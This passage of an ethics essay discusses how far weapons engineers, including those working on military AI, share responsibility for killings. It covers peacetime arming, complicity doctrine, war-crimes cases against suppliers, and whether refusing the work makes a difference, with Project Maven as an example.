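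Forge says that nobody before him had considered weapons research as a supreme-emergency measure, and he devotes a chapter to the question, using the Second World War as his test. Even the atomic bomb doesn't fit the timing of the emergency, though a Nazi monopoly on it would have been as catastrophic as anything Walzer had in mind. Britain was in danger of defeat in 1940, but the first bomb wasn't ready until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Work on a new weapon for an emergency usually has to start before the emergency does, when defeat isn't yet close enough to excuse it. A project that starts in an emergency also tends to continue afterward, as the one at Los Alamos did.

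Most engineers don't need the emergency exception. Someone who thinks people may design ordinary weapons for a just defence can approve of the proximity fuse without calling 1940 an emergency. The exception matters for weapons like the atomic bomb, which kill indiscriminately and which just war theory would otherwise forbid anyone to use.

### Arming before the war

A ban on peacetime work would leave countries to begin their wars with old weapons or none. The Spitfire, the fighter that helped to defeat the German air force over Britain in 1940, first flew in March 1936. British scientists began work on radar a year earlier. If work on both had waited until war began in September 1939, neither would have been ready. Germany was visibly rearming in 1936, but if that threat made the work right, then weapons work can be right while a country is still at peace.

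Engineers can improvise some weapons during a war, but others take years to develop. In 2022 Ukrainians turned hobby drones into weapons within weeks. But the Neptune missile, which they used to sink the Russian cruiser *Moskva* that April, had taken Ukrainian engineers years to develop, and the navy had adopted it in 2020. It is unclear whether those engineers were working in war or in peace. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and was backing an armed revolt in the Donbas, where thousands of people had died, but neither country had declared war and life in Kyiv was fairly normal.

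Such conflicts are common. The United States last declared war in 1942, and has since fought in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Lubin gives more recent examples of preparation that is hard to separate from attack. American cyber forces may place malicious software in an adversary's networks in peacetime, in case they need it later. Israel's foreign intelligence service hid explosives in pagers that members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah carried until the service detonated them in 2024. An engineer who worked on either project might not be able to say what day the fighting began.

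Wartime work also has the faults people find in peacetime work. According to Galliott and Forge, Kalashnikov began designing guns in 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. He could hardly have had a better cause, but the war had ended by the time his rifle was ready.

A country can be at war without being justified in fighting. Russian engineers, like Ukrainian ones, have been working in wartime since 2022. People who hold this view usually say "a just war", which excludes the Russian engineers, but then the difference between the two groups is the justice of the cause rather than whether their country is at war.

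### Whether peacetime work is safer

There is a respectable argument for the opposite rule, that firms should do this work in peacetime, when nobody is in a hurry. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue that AI weapons are "brittle", meaning that the software may fail in conditions it wasn't built for and that operators may not notice. They accept that states may develop such weapons to protect their people, but only with rigorous testing before the weapons reach the field. They also want new tests whenever a weapon moves to a new environment. A force might introduce a system gradually, giving it harder tasks as it proves reliable. An army under attack may not have time for all this.

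Lubin illustrates the danger with an imaginary drone fleet called Emberstrike. Its engineers train it in peacetime on records of fighting in open countryside, and the army then sends it into a city. The software flags people mending rooftop antennas as threats. It produces more alerts than officers can check, and they start approving strikes without looking properly. Lubin admits that the example is exaggerated, but the fault is realistic.

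But Emberstrike is also a reason not to rely on peacetime development, since its engineers had plenty of time and still had the wrong data. Regan and Davidovic themselves prefer data from actual conditions to simulations when the risks are high, and the best source of such data is a war. The engineer in Kharkiv may skip tests that a peacetime laboratory would require, but she finds out within days if her software fails.

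Peacetime work doesn't get much legal supervision either. International law requires most states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but each state does the checking itself. Lubin points out that war-crimes law covers only acts connected with an armed conflict, and that prosecutors have rarely used international criminal law against companies. So a firm that is careless in peacetime may face no legal consequences, even though its choices affect what soldiers do years later. Someone therefore has to require engineers to use the time they have in peacetime to test their systems.

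### Just preparation for war

Traditional just war theory covers little of what happens in the years before a war. Since about 2010, several philosophers have proposed principles of just preparation, or *jus ante bellum*, to fill this gap. In *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (2010), the American philosopher Harry van der Linden asks how a country should prepare so that it fights only just wars and fights them justly. He sets out six principles and concludes that the United States satisfies none of them.

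The Australian philosopher Ned Dobos goes further and doubts that most countries should have standing armed forces. He thinks war can sometimes be right, but that keeping an army ready for it does harm that people seldom count. The army trains soldiers out of their natural horror of killing, and it might seize power. It can also frighten a neighbour into attacking first. Leaders may use it in unjust wars that they sincerely believe are just, and military habits spread into civilian life.

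Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, replies to Dobos in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism* (2021) with the example of a drowning child. Someone who can't swim has no duty to rescue the child, but if they could have foreseen the danger and easily learned to swim, they were wrong not to learn. Fabre calls the duty to learn a "prospective duty". Similarly, a country ought to prepare if it would have a duty to defend people from a murderous attack and can foresee that one is reasonably likely. The duty lapses if preparing is too burdensome, and harm to third parties counts as part of the burden. She thinks the risk that preparing will provoke an attack is low for stable Western democracies and higher for some other countries.

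Fabre's argument is the best answer to the claim that weapons work is wrong in peacetime, because a rescuer has to learn to swim before the child falls in. But she is defending armies, and an army can often make do with the weapons it has. Extending her argument to an engineer would require showing that the existing weapons won't be good enough and that the new one won't do too much harm in other hands. Forge's evidence about copied designs is relevant to the second point after all.

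### Whether arming prevents wars

Both sides make a factual claim about whether arming prevents wars or causes them. If it prevents them, an engineer who builds weapons in peacetime may save more lives than one who builds them in wartime. If it causes them, the peacetime engineer may be helping to start the war she fears.

The evidence that arms races lead to war is old and disputed. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics pointed out that Wallace had counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show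 that arms races cause wars, because countries that expect to fight each other buy weapons for that reason.

Research on deterrence has similar problems. In 1988, Paul Huth examined 58 cases in which a state tried to protect another from a threatened attack, and counted 34 successes. Forces that could reach the fighting quickly made more difference than a country's long-term strength. Other scholars objected that many of the cases weren't attempts at deterrence. Nobody can easily tell whether a state held back out of fear or never meant to attack. Arming probably prevents war in some cases and provokes it in others, depending largely on whether the other side can see that the weapons are for defence.

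AI makes a rival's military strength harder to judge. A general can count tanks in a satellite photograph, but Regan and Davidovic note that nothing on the outside of a weapon shows what its software can do. A state that can't tell what its rival has may assume the worst and field its own system before testing it properly. Regan and Davidovic therefore advise governments to publish how they test AI weapons, and to stop talking about an "AI arms race" or a decisive advantage. Firms that sell weapons by warning about rivals encourage the kind of talk the two want governments to stop.

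### War games with drones

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) provides some of the better evidence on how a new weapon affects a crisis. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, gave groups of national security professionals a scenario in which an adversary shoots down an American military aircraft. The aircraft was a drone for some groups, chosen at random, and had a crew for the others. The scenario was otherwise the same, so any difference in the responses must come from the missing crew or from chance.

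Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, and that none of the teams that lost a drone did. Experiments like this can't include very many teams, and the players don't have to answer to voters or a president. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A real case is roughly consistent with the war games. In June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident didn't start a wider war because the aircraft had nobody on board. But it came closer to starting one than the war games would suggest. President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone.

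Lin-Greenberg also argues that leaders are readier to send aircraft into disputes when they risk no pilots, so drones may make clashes milder but more frequent. He writes in his later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. An engineer who builds a drone in peacetime may find that her government uses it without going to war.

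The war games also tested only what happens when a country loses a drone. In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general, in Baghdad, and Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases that housed American troops. The drone's lack of a pilot did not calm Iran's leaders. Autonomous weapons might be even worse in a crisis because, as Regan and Davidovic warn, an adversary may not know whether a machine's behaviour reflects a human decision.

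### Four engineers

On this view, an engineer who began working on Ukrainian drones after Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022 is clearly justified, because her country is at war and its cause is just. But if she had started that January, with Russian troops massed on the border, her work would count as wrong, even though she would have been doing the same work for almost the same reasons. It is hard to believe that the work was wrong in January and became right when the invasion began.

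The rule gives the wrong answer in Poland. A Polish engineer who designs a system for shooting down attack drones works in peacetime, so under the rule she should stop, even though she can see across the border in Ukraine what the system is for. She also has time to test it, which engineers in Ukraine often lack. Fabre's argument applies well to her work, but it would apply less well if she were designing long-range missiles that Russia might see as preparation for a first strike.

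Both of these engineers have good evidence that their customer faces, or may soon face, an unjust attack and that their product will help to stop it. Engineers often have such evidence in a just war, which is why the line between war and peace seems plausible. But an engineer can look at the evidence directly. She can also ask Rotblat's question, whether her reason for starting still holds, every year instead of waiting for a war to end.

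An American engineer who worked on targeting software during the 2026 operations against Iran did so while her country was fighting. If that is enough, her work was justified. If the war also has to be just, her case depends on whether Iran posed a grave threat that only force could have stopped. If she thinks it did not, the start of the bombing does not justify her work. The rule also doesn't cover most of the people involved, who did their work before the operations began. The strikes that Stanley praised took 38 days, long enough to update a system but not to build a new one. Engineers had built up Maven over the previous nine years, without knowing that anyone would use it on Iran.

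The last engineer works for a firm that sells armed drones to a country at peace. Under the rule, her work is wrong whoever the customer is. That is too simple, because selling air defences to Taiwan is very different from selling attack drones to a dictator who has massacred protesters. Fabre argues that people who let their government arm such a regime may later have a duty to protect its victims, even by force.

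A friendly country that buys weapons can later become hostile. In the 1970s the United States sold 80 F-14 fighters to Iran, then an ally under the Shah, and delivered all but one before the 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power. The United States cut off spare parts, but Iran flew the aircraft against Iraq in the 1980s and kept some in service for decades.

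## How far the maker answers for the killing

Someone other than the maker nearly always uses a weapon, often years later. The engineers who designed the F-14, for example, did not fly it for Iran. Most people in this dispute still think makers share some responsibility when a customer uses a weapon wrongly, but they disagree about how much. The answer matters to an engineer deciding whether to resign and to a victim who wants to sue. In wartime it may also matter to an enemy deciding whether the engineer is a target.

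### What complicity is

Suppose an air force uses an American firm's drone to bomb a crowded market on purpose. The officer who orders the attack and the operator who carries it out commit the murder together. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) call such people co-principals and hold each of them fully responsible. They define complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits, so the firm's engineers may be complicit in the bombing.

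An engineer who helped build a drone that a government used to bomb a market may be complicit in the deaths if she knew that this customer bombs markets, even if she worked only for her salary and is horrified by the bombing. Helping to cause harm doesn't by itself make someone complicit. A lorry driver who delivered the drone in a crate marked "tractor parts" helped to cause the deaths, but he had no reason to suspect what he was carrying. A man who hates the people in the market and cheers at the news isn't complicit either, because intending harm isn't enough and he did nothing to help kill them.

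People can also benefit from a wrong without being complicit in it. If the firm's shares rise after the attack, a pensioner whose fund already held some of them is slightly richer. He may have a duty to give up the money, but receiving it didn't help anyone carry out the bombing.

### What makes complicity worse

In their 2013 book, also called *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin say that blame for complicity depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much the contribution matters, and how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives their formula, which in words is:

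blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily, know that they are contributing, and know that what they are contributing to is wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has contributed to the robbery, but his responsibility is zero, so his blame is too. The formula also allows someone to be blameworthy without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, because its first half can be large even when the second half, which covers shared purpose, is zero. This matters for arms makers, who usually want to sell a product and don't want civilians to die.

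The size of a contribution depends partly on whether the wrong could easily have happened without it. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution, while a second gunman who waits in reserve and never fires makes one that only might have been essential. This factor is relevant to the excuse that somebody else would have done the work. The size of a contribution also depends on how close the act was to the harm, whether it could be undone, and whether the person helped make the plan or only went along with it.

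Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, disagrees about the bank teller. He thinks an accomplice has always done something blameworthy, so a blameless teller would not be an accomplice. The dispute is mostly about the word "accomplice", but it helps to separate what an engineer contributed from whether she had a choice. An American programmer who can find another job in a month has little excuse. A colleague on a work visa, who may have to leave the country 60 days after losing her job, has a better one, though no one is threatening her life.

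### Three employees of one firm

Suppose the firm whose drone hit the market also sells image-recognition software. Ruth maintains the firm's billing system. Marek trained a general vision model that farms and warehouses use to recognise objects, and other staff later adapted it to find targets. Priya tunes how the drone steers itself over the last few hundred metres to whatever the operator has picked.

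Ruth's case is fairly clear. Every firm needs to send invoices, and sending them late wouldn't affect how the drone flies. She knows what her employer sells, so she can't claim to be as innocent as the lorry driver, but her contribution is so small and remote that it would be harsh to blame her for the bombing. She may still have a good reason to leave, for instance if she can't bear to work there.

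Priya's contribution is large and close to the killing. The drone hits its targets because of her code, which she wrote for that purpose. Whether she is complicit in this bombing depends mainly on what she knew about the customer. If the air force had bombed markets before, and she had read about it, she knowingly helped it to do so again. If it had a good record and the attack came as a complete surprise, she is responsible for building a weapon but hardly for that massacre.

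Marek is the hardest of the three to judge. When he trained the model he knew of no military customer, so he had something like the truck designer's excuse that he didn't make it for killing. That excuse gets weaker once he learns about the targeting work, because each later improvement is a new contribution that he makes knowingly. The targeting software may be useless without his model, but several other people's decisions separate his work from any death. Lepora and Goodin count both how essential a contribution is and how close it is to the harm, but they don't say how to weigh one against the other, so two careful people could apply the same factors to Marek and reach different answers.

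The formula can also give misleading results. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and Ruth secretly approves of bombing the market. She might score 1 for responsibility, 1 for badness, 0.01 for contribution and 1 for shared purpose, which comes to 1.01. Priya knew the customer's record but hates what it does, so she scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, which comes to 0.5. By this formula, Ruth is about twice as blameworthy as Priya. Ruth may well be the nastier person, but it is hard to believe she answers for more of the killing. Giving shared purpose a small enough scale would reverse the order, and the formula provides no way to decide which scale is right. The factors are therefore much more useful as a list of things to find out than as numbers to add up.

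Lepora and Goodin judge people partly by what they could and should have known, so people mostly can't escape blame by not asking questions. But it is hard to say how much an employee must find out. Shaad Hussain, the Cisco engineer, at least tried to learn whether his own product went to the Israeli military, though he couldn't. An employer's refusal to answer such a question is a reason for suspicion.

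### When the war is just

Now suppose the air force is defending its country and the drone hits an invading tank. If killing the crew is justified, nobody is complicit in a wrong, and Priya has helped to do something good. Her work is the same as before, so a maker's guilt can depend on facts about a war that she cannot control.

A just cause doesn't excuse everything, because armies in just wars also attack the wrong people. If Priya knows that one brigade regularly uses her drones on ambulances, she has a reason to stop supplying that brigade even if its country was invaded. But if a drone misses a tank and hits a house because of a defect that she had found and hidden, she is to blame directly rather than as an accomplice, because the operator did nothing wrong.

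If the war is unjust, Priya may answer for the deaths of enemy soldiers as well as for attacks on civilians. Traditional just war theory lets soldiers on both sides kill each other, so she would be complicit only in attacks that break the rules of fighting. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects this equality in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004). He argues that "unjust combatants", who fight without a just cause, generally do wrong even when they kill only soldiers. If he is right, an engineer who knowingly supplies an aggressor shares responsibility for nearly every death her weapon causes, including those from its most accurate strikes. McMahan has the better argument, since people who take up arms against an invader have done nothing to lose their right to live. A Russian drone engineer therefore can't excuse himself by pointing out that his drones hit only Ukrainian trenches.

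### Choosing an employer and a weapon

Aaron Fichtelberg (2006), who taught criminal justice at the University of Delaware, derived duties for engineers in the arms industry from just war theory. He argued that they have a "second order responsibility" like that of an accessory to a crime. They don't decide when to fight, but they choose whom to work for, so they should ask whether the firm sells to aggressive or unstable governments. He is stricter about what they work on, and says nobody may design a weapon that is inherently cruel, indiscriminate or "unchivalrous". His examples include biological weapons and, more unusually, camouflage that lets soldiers pass as children.

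He calls weapons such as flamethrowers and landmines "morally mixed", because they have a few legitimate uses and many bad ones. He thinks designers of dual-use equipment do wrong if they know that its main use will break the rules of just war. By this test Marek did nothing wrong while farms and warehouses were the main users, but that would change if most of the orders came from an army that bombs markets.

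Fichtelberg supports his view with the case of Gustav Krupp, the German arms manufacturer whom the Allies indicted at Nuremberg for his part in planning aggressive war, although he held no military command. This is weaker evidence than Fichtelberg suggests, because Krupp was too ill to stand trial, and in 1948 an American tribunal acquitted his son Alfried and the firm's other directors of the charges about aggressive war. The tribunal did convict most of them, but for using slave labour.

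Fichtelberg also says that the designer of a normal weapon isn't responsible if soldiers use it against civilians. That is right when the attack is a surprise, but too lenient when the customer regularly attacks civilians. His own rule about choosing an employer would cover many of those cases. He leaves open how responsible engineers are when they make one small part of a large system, as most people who work on military AI do.

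### Blaming the firm

A large project can do great wrong even when each employee contributes only a little. In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) accuses technologists and defence contractors of complicity in Israel's conduct there. He also argues that military AI splits responsibility among software designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, so there may be no one who takes full responsibility for the result.

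Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, suggests holding responsible not only individuals but also groups within the military-industrial complex, such as firms, and the complex as a whole. Holding a firm responsible makes good sense. Its sales staff may know who the customer is while its engineers know how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and the directors can require them to share this information. A court can fine the firm or order it to pay victims. The military-industrial complex has no directors or bank account, so it is much less clear what blaming it would achieve.

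Taylor was mainly worried about responsibility gaps, where a machine does wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible. He has since become more doubtful that collective responsibility can fill these gaps, concluding in a later paper that it would be "of limited use". Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, answers that in almost all cases some person is plainly responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon. He is probably right, but the commander's guilt doesn't make the supplier innocent. Blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided, so someone who knowingly helps a murderer doesn't become half as guilty because a second person helped too.

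When a firm has to pay a large fine, an ordinary employee may lose her job while the executives who signed the contract keep their bonuses. Punishing the firm should therefore not replace blaming those executives, but add to it.

### The men who sold poison

Courts have convicted suppliers of helping to commit war crimes, though rarely. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that supplied Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide for killing lice in barracks and clothing. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The prosecution had to show that the men supplied the gas knowing it would be used to kill human beings, but not that they wanted anyone to die.

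The court convicted Bruno Tesch, who owned the firm, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the British hanged them both. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had told it that Drosihn would not be guilty, even if he knew about the killing, unless he was in a position to influence the supply or prevent it. That test would protect Ruth, and perhaps Priya too if her managers make all the decisions about customers. As a moral rule it is too lenient on employees, who can at least stop contributing, but it is sensible to reserve the harshest punishment for the people who could have stopped the sale.

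Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses this chemical, but Saddam Hussein's government made mustard gas from it and used the gas on Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. A Dutch court convicted Van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. Under Dutch law, knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result can count as intending it, and the appeal court found in 2007 that he knew what Iraq would do with the chemical. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence didn't show that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. The appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands later cut the sentence by six months.

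Both products had ordinary civilian uses, but the courts still held the sellers responsible after finding that they knew about the killing. Neither man, however, sold a general tool to thousands of customers. An AI firm's lawyers would say that their client knew only that an army used its model, not that the army would use it to commit a particular kind of crime.

### Purpose and knowledge at the International Criminal Court

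The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), seems to require more for a conviction than the Hamburg court did. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. The Case Matrix Network contrasts this with the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which required only that helpers knew their acts would assist the crime. Under the ICC's test, an arms dealer can therefore argue that his purpose was to make money and that he was indifferent to how the weapons were used.

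David Scheffer, who led the American delegation in the negotiations, thinks this reads too much into the word "purpose". In a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy, Inc* (Scheffer 2010), he argued that the negotiators did not mean it to require that the helper share the criminal's intention. On his view a dealer might be guilty without wanting anyone dead, but the text is ambiguous enough that a defendant would certainly contest that reading.

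Prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the person need only make it "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime" (quoted in CJAD's *Common purpose*). Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* criticizes discussions of arms suppliers for often overlooking this provision and treating purpose as the only mental test. The provision would fit Priya if she kept supplying a unit that she knew was planning to bomb markets, but not if she had only a vague fear that some customer might misuse the drone.

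Nobody has yet tested this on an arms supplier. Campaigners asked the ICC to look into European arms companies whose products the coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used in Yemen. *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law* (Aksenova, 2021) examined whether either provision could apply to the companies' executives. *General Legal Terms* explains that the court can try a company's employees but not the company. It can generally try them only if the conduct took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. The United States, Israel and Russia are not members.

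Software gives no special protection from criminal liability. Wilmshurst et al. (2026) write that an international crime is a crime "whether committed using a gun or a computer". In December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published a policy on crimes committed with digital tools. According to the passage quoted by GMA Network, the office is prepared to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators".

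### Cisco and the American courts

Victims who can't get anyone prosecuted may try to sue for damages. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, sued Cisco in California. They alleged that its engineers there helped to design the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that the authorities used to find believers, whom they then tortured. According to the complaint, Cisco's marketing in China promised that the system would serve the campaign against Falun Gong. No court has decided whether any of this is true. If it is, Cisco did far more than sell a general product. According to the summary of Lepora and Goodin's book, consultants who customise a database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are co-principals, just as the getaway driver is in a bank robbery.

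In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). They had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims about violations of international law. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new kinds of claim under the statute, so nobody can use it to sue a company for aiding torture. The plaintiffs had also relied on the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The majority ruled that this doesn't include people who only assist, and two of the three dissenting justices agreed with that result.

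The US Supreme Court did not decide whether liability requires purpose or only knowledge. Cisco had raised that question, but the Court left it out when it agreed to hear the case in January. So the ruling doesn't clear Cisco morally or establish that its alleged conduct was lawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that everyone agreed the conduct, if proved, would violate international law. The majority reasoned that Congress, not the courts, should decide who can sue, and Congress could still pass a law that lets victims do so.

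In 2024 a jury ordered the military contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison. Three weeks after the Cisco decision, CACI (2026) argued in a brief that courts can no longer recognise such claims.

American weapons makers have strong protection from lawsuits. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, partly because it reasoned that neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of care to people the forces attack in combat. In a separate 1988 case, the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications and the contractor disclosed the dangers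 it knew about. An engineer whose software confuses buses with troop carriers therefore has a legal as well as a moral reason to report the problem in writing.

### Whether the enemy may attack the makers

If Priya shares responsibility for an unjust attack, the people she endangers might claim a right to attack her. On Walzer's traditional view, an army may bomb workers in a tank factory while they are at work, but not at home, and may not target people who make soldiers' food. He reasons that soldiers need tanks to fight, but need food because they are human beings.

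McMahan thinks people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, whatever kind of product they make and whether or not they wear a uniform. For example, executives at the United Fruit Company persuaded the American government to organise the 1954 coup in Guatemala, and he thinks killing them could have been justified if it would have prevented the coup. By the same reasoning, engineers on the just side aren't liable to attack at all, so Russia has no right to kill a Ukrainian drone designer, however many tanks her drones have destroyed.

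Fabre criticised Walzer's distinction in a 2009 article, *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, because an army can't fight without food any more than it can without guns. She still thinks most individual workers of either kind contribute too little for an enemy to be justified in killing them. This seems right for Ruth and Marek. Priya contributes more, but killing her would also have to prevent some harm. Her death might save lives if she rewrites the guidance code every fortnight to get round new jamming, but it would save nobody if she finished the code last year and the army has its copies.

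The law gives makers more protection than McMahan does, and that protection doesn't depend on which side is just. Civilians lose their immunity only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm, or to kill or injure protected people, and is meant to help one side against the other. The act must also cause the harm in a single step, or be an integral part of an operation that causes it. Designing and producing weapons normally fails that last test. Priya is a civilian while she works in an office, but she could temporarily lose her protection if she sat with a brigade and adjusted the drones for that night's raid.

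By the ICRC's standard, scientists who design weapons are ordinarily civilians. Some of the experts whom the ICRC consulted doubted that this rule could hold for a person whose knowledge might decide a war, such as a nuclear scientist in the Second World War. Israel acted on a similar doubt in June 2025, when it killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists, some of them at home with their families.

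Buildings get less protection than people. An army may attack a building that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A drone factory usually qualifies, and Russia and Ukraine have bombed each other's. The workers inside remain civilians, so the attacker must count their likely deaths when judging whether the attack is proportionate.

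In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to another in Bahrain damaged it. Iranian media presented the Bahrain attack as a response to the support such centres gave to enemy forces. Amazon sells storage and processing to the Pentagon, as the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (2026) points out, but that doesn't make every Amazon building a lawful target. Whether these data centres were lawful targets depends on what they were being used for. A data centre that ran targeting software might qualify, though the attacker would also have to consider the hospitals and banks that used the same machines.

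Later that month Iran's Revolutionary Guards went further. They named more than a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Palantir, as targets for their alleged part in killing Iranians, and told employees in the region to leave their workplaces. A warning can reduce deaths, but it doesn't make an office a military objective. A regional office may have no employees who have worked on weapons, and even an engineer like Priya would normally be a civilian while working there.

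## Whether refusing to do the work changes anything

Priya tunes how her firm's drone steers itself. She can end her part in the bombing of markets by resigning, but her employer will then advertise the post, and a few months later someone else may be doing the work just as well. Many people in her position conclude that they may as well stay. How good an excuse that is depends partly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the work if a given person or firm refused.

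### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, published the best-known example in 1973. George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons and wants to refuse. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would go to another young chemist who has no scruples about the work and would advance the research faster.

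A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, must conclude that George should accept the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would develop more slowly. Galliott makes the same argument about firms, warning that a "less reputable manufacturer" steps in when a careful one withdraws.

Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong, though he didn't dispute the consequences. He objected that utilitarianism would require George to drop a conviction he had built his life around as soon as another man's eagerness made that useful, and he called this an attack on George's integrity. He also held that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, so George isn't responsible for his rival's research in the way he would be for his own.

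### Putting figures on the argument

Leaving integrity aside for a moment, George can compare the harm that follows from each choice. If he refuses, the expected harm is

p × (harm if replaced) + (1 − p) × (harm if the post stays empty)

where p is the chance that someone else takes the post. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm is 10 if George takes the job, 11 if the keener chemist replaces him, and 6 if the post stays empty. Refusing then leads to 11p + 6(1 − p), which simplifies to 6 + 5p. If there is an even chance of a replacement, that comes to 8.5, and George does less harm by refusing. If a replacement is certain, it comes to 11, and he does more. The two choices are equal when p is 0.8, so refusing is better only when p is below 0.8.

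The argument depends heavily on the figure of 11 for the rival's harm. If the rival would do exactly as much harm as George, refusing leads to 6 + 4p, which is less than 10 unless a replacement is certain, and equal to 10 if it is. So the fact that someone else would do the work shows at most that refusing is pointless. To show that he reduces harm by taking the job, George also needs evidence that the other person would do more harm. Most people who use this excuse have never met their replacement, so they probably don't have that evidence.

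The 6 can also be wrong. If nobody updates the guidance software on Ukraine's drones, more Ukrainians may die, which would make an empty post the worst of the three outcomes. A high chance of replacement would then be good, because the army would get its software even if one engineer refused to work on it.

The formula also leaves out where the replacement comes from. If George accepts the post, his keener rival may join another laboratory and advance the research there. If George refuses and the rival takes the post, the other laboratory has to find somebody else. George's refusal leaves one fewer chemist willing to do this work, so somewhere a post may stay empty for longer or cost more to fill. An engineer who is certain she would be replaced can therefore still make a small difference to the industry by refusing.

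### Integrity, numbers, precedent and habit

Integrity isn't always a strong enough reason to refuse. Williams's other example is Jim, a traveller who comes upon a captain about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. Jim can see the nineteen people he would save, whereas George would give up his convictions for years in return for a delay that may never happen. An engineer who says she is staying to prevent something worse is usually much more like George.

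A supplier can be complicit even if others could have taken its place. Dutch courts convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity for selling Iraq the ingredients for mustard gas, although other traders could have sold them.

Another objection is that a firm can replace any one member of a team but not the whole team at once. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they risked little by making the threat, and it was easy to believe. No protest over military work at a large AI firm has involved close to that share of the staff. People who would join a large walkout may also keep working because each expects the others to.

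A refusal can also affect later decisions. Managers may avoid a contract because staff refused to work on the last one, and a customer may avoid a supplier whose staff have refused work before. But managers can learn how to prevent further refusals.

Finally, the harm George does in the job may rise above 10. He might start as a reluctant chemist who works slowly and end up as a head of department, proud of the results. Rotblat saw something like this among his colleagues at Los Alamos. If George's harm rises to 10.5, refusing is better whenever p is below 0.9. If it rises to 11, he does as much harm as his rival would, and refusing is never worse. He would also have to hide his reason for being there, since a laboratory wouldn't knowingly pay someone to slow its research down.

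### Who took over Project Maven

Project Maven is a fairly good test of whether other firms will replace one that refuses, because Google left. According to Fortune (2018), more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition and about a dozen were resigning when the company decided to let its contract lapse. Other firms soon replaced it. Anduril was working on Maven by early 2019, and in December 2019 Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken over Google's part. Forbes later found that Microsoft and Amazon had together received Maven work worth about $50 million.

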